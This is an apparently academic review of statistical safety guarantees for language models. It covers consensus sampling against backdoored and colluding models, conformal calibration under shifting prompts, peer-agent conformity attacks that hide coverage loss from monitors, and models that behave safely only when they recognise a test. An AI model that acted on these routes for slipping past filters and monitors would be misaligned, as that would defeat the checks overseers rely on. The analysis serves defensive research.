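In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical for everyday tasks such as mathematics or diagnosis. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but always returns an answer. If every round fails, it takes the s rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

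Their bound on the risk is

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The second term is the old abstention rate multiplied by ρ. Cui and colleagues treat it as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks quickly as R grows. This replaces abstention with an assumption that the models overlap enough for R rounds almost never to fail. They argue that a safe majority ensures that Z is above zero, but that is not so. If no two models ever give the same answer, Z is zero even when most of them are safe, and the second term is simply ρ.

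The guarantee for Reliable Consensus Sampling also requires at least as many models as rounds, so three models allow only three rounds. In the earlier example, all three rounds fail 17% of the time. Consensus sampling would then abstain, but Reliable Consensus Sampling returns the backdoor if at least two of the three rejected answers contain it. The method keeps two of the three answers, so at least one of those kept contains the backdoor, and the 90% probability that model C gives it is the highest of all. Reliable Consensus Sampling therefore returns the backdoor 9.5% of the time, while consensus sampling has a risk of at most 0.003%.

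With ten rounds, the final choice would add only about 0.006% to the risk, but consensus sampling already abstains just 0.3% of the time, so the new method would have little abstention to remove. The new method helps most when overlap is low, which is also when its bound is weakest.

Cui and colleagues tested both methods in simulations. They derived the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on collections of harmful requests, then altered these probabilities to imitate models controlled by an attacker. Their "safe rate" is the share of all attempts that end with an answer from a safe model. The other attempts end in either an abstention or an answer from an unsafe model.

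| Setting and method | Answer from a safe model | Abstention | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority, Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude, Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling has a much higher safe rate because it never abstains, but it also delivers answers from unsafe models about twice as often. Unsafe models' share of the answers given falls from 28% to 17%, or from 91% to 32% when the models collude. These figures don't measure harm, because an unsafe model can write a harmless answer. Consensus sampling accepts an unsafe model's answers only as often as the s lowest probabilities allow, while the final choice in Reliable Consensus Sampling has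 no such limit.

In a compromise from the same paper, the program flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or answer, which halves both the abstentions and the added risk. In another extension, when someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the program identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. This could help with harms that are eventually discovered, but not with a hidden message that nobody ever finds.

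## What is left of a guarantee when prompts or surroundings change?

The bound for consensus sampling holds for every prompt, so it doesn't depend on where the prompts come from. A guarantee from calibration applies to new cases only if they are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Once a chatbot is in use, this condition can fail in at least five ways.

| Change | What stops matching | What can still hold |
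|---|---|---|
| New topics | The prompts | Reweighted calibration, if some old prompts resemble the new ones |
| New mix of users | The size of each group | Limits calibrated separately for each group |
| Prompts chosen to cause failure | The prompts, which now depend on the system's weaknesses | Bounds for every prompt |
| Updated model | The answers and their scores | Bounds that hold for any model, such as VALID's |
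| Surroundings that alter behaviour, such as a recognised test or messages from other agents | The answers to the same prompts | Ratio limits and exact checks applied to each answer during use |

### A 20% rate inside a 1% average

Suppose pregnant patients send 4% of a medical chatbot's prompts and get harmful advice 20% of the time, while everyone else gets it 0.21% of the time. The average risk is

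0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 0.21% = 1.0%.

In 1,000 calibration prompts, the maker would expect about ten harmful answers, eight of them among the 40 or so prompts from pregnant patients. The total doesn't show this concentration. The maker would see it by sorting the examples by group, but only if they had recorded which patients were pregnant.

The average risk also changes with the mix of users, even if the risk for each group stays the same. If pregnant patients start sending 10% of the prompts, the average risk rises to 2.2%. If a maternity clinic adopts the chatbot for its patients, the risk is 20%.

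### Why no data set can cover every prompt

Dividing users into ever smaller groups doesn't give a limit on the risk for each prompt because, as Barber and colleagues explain, without further assumptions the risk could jump at any single input.

If a calibration method must keep the risk of harmful advice at or below 1% on every prompt, it allows little more than a chatbot that ignores the prompt, answers a random 1% of the time and otherwise declines. Suppose one version of a chatbot is harmless everywhere, and a second is identical except that it always gives harmful advice on a prompt that makes up one in a billion of those it receives. A calibration set of 10,000 examples has only a one in 100,000 chance of containing that prompt, so the two versions almost always produce the same data. The method must make the second version decline the prompt about 99% of the time, and because the data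 don't distinguish the versions, it must make the first decline just as often. The same is true of every other rare prompt.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at a given input, and the risk on one prompt is such an average.

Assuming that similar prompts have similar risks would avoid the problem. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because innocent rewordings changed the risk substantially in tests by Angell and colleagues.

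Error limits can be guaranteed within each group of a restricted family, even if the groups overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, then use the most cautious one. A pregnant patient with kidney disease would get the more cautious of the two groups' thresholds. Whether the result is useful depends on how flexible the family is. Its flexibility is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is far below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, the method is close to the best of its kind. For many families, if it is more than about twice the total number of calibration cases, no method does essentially better than setting a much stricter limit on the overall error rate.

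### Separate limits for named groups

Group-wise calibration requires the maker to know the group of every calibration example and every new prompt, and to have enough examples from each group. A 1% limit that holds on average over calibration sets requires at least 99 examples from a group, or about 2,500 prompts in total if the group sends 4% of them. For the limit to hold with 95% confidence, the group needs about 300 examples, none with a harmful answer, or about 7,500 prompts in total. For it to hold with 95% confidence in ten groups at once, each group needs about 530 such examples.

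Risk limits set for each group still hold when the mix of groups changes. If every group's risk is at most 1%, the average risk is too, whatever the groups' sizes. This still assumes that the distribution of prompts and answers within each group stays the same.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange the groups as a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom. The system first tries the threshold for a question's smallest group. If the answer is too uncertain to pass, the system tries the thresholds for the broader groups in turn, and abstains if the answer passes none of them.

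The test used 1,172 school science questions, and at most 10% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials. The table compares the two methods with an unchanged mix.

| Model and method | Questions answered | Average error rate | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
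| Qwen3-4B, single threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, tree of groups | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tree of groups | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

The tree's error rates are so far below 10% that it may have succeeded as much because it is conservative overall as because it uses groups. The same two models did worse on a harder benchmark, where Qwen answered nothing and the error rate in Llama's worst group exceeded the limit by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

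The single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in more than the permitted 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets, but the exact binomial bound is valid for any sample size. More likely, it happened because they choose the least strict passing threshold out of 100 without requiring all the stricter ones to pass too. Chance variation in the test half would also push some trials above 10%.

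The proof for the tree also doesn't quite give an error limit for each group. A hard question that fails its own group's threshold can still get an answer under the threshold for all questions. The limit there applies to the average over all questions that reach that level, so one group's error rate can exceed it if the other groups' rates are low enough.

### Reweighting old examples

A maker with labelled examples from the old use but only unlabelled prompts from the new one can give more weight to the examples that resemble the new prompts. Suppose 10% of 1,000 calibration questions are about newborns, but half of the new questions are. Each calibration question about newborns gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The program then sets the threshold as usual, except that it weights each score. Because the new case's score is unknown, the program treats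 it as the worst possible score and gives it a weight of its own.

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction in 2019. Its guarantee is exact if the weights are exact and only the prompts have changed, meaning that each prompt still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in the data. A common measure of the effective number of examples is

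(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 360 here instead of 1,000. If only 1% of the calibration questions were about newborns, their weights would be 50 and the effective number would be about 40. The worst-case score for a new question about newborns would then make up 4.8% of the total weight. That alone exceeds a 1% limit, so the system would have to withhold every such answer. If no calibration question were about newborns, there would be nothing to reweight.

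For text, the weights are hard to estimate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. An old prompt gets a high weight if the classifier mistakes it for a new one. To avoid useless answer sets, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. They guarantee the target coverage minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between old and new prompts. The maker can't measure this gap without labels from the new use.

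The experiments calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 models, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the answer sets slightly larger, and some pairs still missed the target.

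When the groups are known and only their sizes change, the problem is easier. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate each group's share of the new cases, λ_k, by running a classifier on a batch of them. They then choose the smallest threshold q for which

Σ λ_k · m_k(q)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α, summed over the groups k,

where n_k is the number of calibration cases in group k and m_k(q) is the number of those with scores of at most q. The classifier may misjudge individual cases, as long as its estimated shares are right on average.

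In a test with 26 groups of images and 100 different mixes, this method reached its 95% target in every mix, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it in some. Using the threshold for the hardest group also met the target every time but was far too cautious. Another version uses the calibration images most similar to the new one instead of group labels. It met the target in most mixes but has no proven guarantee. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers from Llama-3-8B in varying mixtures of trivia and school mathematics. On average, the share of false answers caught was close to the target with or without reweighting, but it varied less between mixtures when reweighting was used.

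### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires feedback after each answer on whether that answer was wrong, but it needs neither groups nor a sample of new prompts. The threshold becomes stricter by γ(1 − α) after an error and looser by γα after any other case, where γ is a step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, the steps are 0.009 and 0.001, so nine cases without an error undo the change from one error.

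This forces the long-run error rate towards 10%, whatever order the cases arrive in. For scores between 0 and 1, the rate over 10,000 cases is within one percentage point of the target, provided the threshold never reaches the end of its range. But the rate counts abstentions as successes, so it can be much lower than the error rate among the answers given.

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds in June 2026. When the data changed gradually, as with news articles sorted by date, the fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive threshold in just one. The results were much worse when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. The three changes were from names in news articles to names in social media posts, from names in news articles to names in Wikipedia, and from trivia to Google queries. Kotte tested several models on each change, for a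 total of 16 runs, all with a target of at most 10% risk among the answers given.

The fixed and adaptive thresholds each missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs. The two successes of each method came from different models, which abstained on almost every input in those runs. Without abstention, the models' average loss on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. The same paper's lower bound on abstention implies that any method that met the target would have had to decline at least about 33% to 82% of inputs.

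The adaptive result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kotte's update rule, as printed, makes the threshold for answering less strict after an error, the reverse of the usual rule. In eight of the 16 adaptive runs, the model answered at least 90% of the inputs, as one would expect from a reversed sign. With a correct rule, the models would probably have abstained more, but they would not have been any better at the new tasks.

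Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, which is told whether each answer was right even when the system withheld it. For each threshold, the monitor keeps an upper bound on the average risk so far, and the system answers only at thresholds where this bound is within the limit. The monitor certified none of the 16 runs, and there were no violations because the system released no answers. The monitor was more useful when the limit was achievable. With a limit of 40%, one model calibrated on news answered 56% of the social media inputs without a violation.

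Kotte attributes the difference between the methods to feedback, and proves that a system that receives outcomes only for released answers can't keep its observed error rate within a limit at all times, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. But the same argument applies to a system with full feedback, which must also release an answer before receiving the outcome. The monitor's bound describes past cases, so after 10,000 correct answers, a sudden change could let hundreds of wrong ones through before the bound exceeded 10%.

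*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compares ten methods on 16 deliberately unfavourable orderings of medical exam questions and school mathematics problems. Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit in at least one run for 15 of the orderings, and ordinary conformal risk control did so for four. The paper's own method, whose bound holds at every moment, never broke the limit, but it gave no answers in nine orderings. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only a long-run average, so a violation along the way doesn't contradict its theory, but it does matter to a maker who needs the limit to hold throughout.

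### Prompts chosen because they fail

An attacker who discovers that the medical chatbot gives harmful advice on 20% of pregnancy questions can send only those, and one who finds a prompt that always produces harmful advice can keep sending it. The 1% average still describes the original population of prompts, but the attacker doesn't draw from that population. Limits on the failure rate within named groups don't help either, because the attacker can pick the worst prompts within a group. Reweighting requires a stable set of new prompts to match, and an attacker can change prompts as soon as the maker has adjusted the weights.

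Adaptive conformal inference's guarantee on the long-run average error rate can still hold, because it applies to any sequence of cases. But a 1% limit allows 100 harmful answers in 10,000 queries, and all of them could go to the attacker. The maker would also have to find out which answers were harmful.

Bounds that hold for every prompt don't depend on how someone chose the prompt, but their assumptions still have to hold. The bound for consensus sampling is useless if an attacker's wording works on all the models. VALID avoids this problem because its guide model never sees the prompt.

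### The same question after other agents have answered

Sometimes the questions stay the same and the model's behaviour changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, so that the set of answers contained the correct one 90% of the time. They then showed the models the same kind of questions with an invented conversation of six messages from supposed peer agents.

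When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. When the peers disagreed or were all correct, it rose to about 94%. In the paper's illustration, the calibrated rule keeps every answer whose probability is at least 0.42. The model alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55. After it reads the peers' messages, that probability drops to 0.25 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

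An attacker can hide most of the damage from a maker who monitors average coverage. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, which requires no knowledge of the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage only from 90% to 86%.

The attack can also defeat a published rule under which a system acts by itself if the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person for help. When the peers turned the combined system's top answer from correct to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%.

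Reweighting has no effect here because the questions haven't changed, so every weight is 1. Treating the conversation as part of the prompt doesn't help either, because the attacker writes the conversation and can change it at will. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four below target. Calibrating on examples that include the misleading peers restored 90% coverage, but only by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The combined system then acted by itself on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when it was calibrated and used without peers. Calibrating this way also requires the maker to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

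Vulnerability differed greatly between models. With separate thresholds, coverage under pressure was 90% for Gemma-9B and 61% for Qwen-7B, although the two were about equally confident when they answered alone. The share of answers a model changes under pressure predicted coverage much better than that confidence did, and developers can measure it before they deploy a model.

### Updated models and recognised tests

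An update to the model can break calibration in the same way, as Chen and colleagues found when they moved a claim filter from one model to another. A bound from repeated sampling of one prompt also no longer holds, because it describes the old model's output distribution. VALID's bound on forbidden answers still holds because it doesn't include the capable model's probabilities, though the update may change how many good answers VALID rejects.

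A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because the calibration data themselves are misleading. Suppose a model never gives harmful answers when it believes that it is being tested, and otherwise does so with probability h. If it takes a share r of calibration prompts and a share f of real ones for tests, the measured risk is (1 − r)h and the real risk is (1 − f)h. The real risk is therefore

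(1 − f)/(1 − r)

times the measured one. With r at 95% and f at 5%, this factor is 19, so a certified limit of 1% allows a real rate of 19%. More calibration data of the same kind would make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. The maker would need to know r and f, or calibrate on real use that the model can't distinguish from other real use.

An exact check that runs on every answer, such as a proof checker, doesn't depend on how the model behaved earlier, and neither does VALID's bound. Consensus sampling is less secure. Its theorem still holds, but the belief that enough of the models are safe may rest on tests that the models recognised as tests.

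A calibrated safety filter also runs on every answer, but its threshold comes from the calibration set. If the model detected the test and gave almost no harmful answers during it, the filter may block nothing at that threshold.
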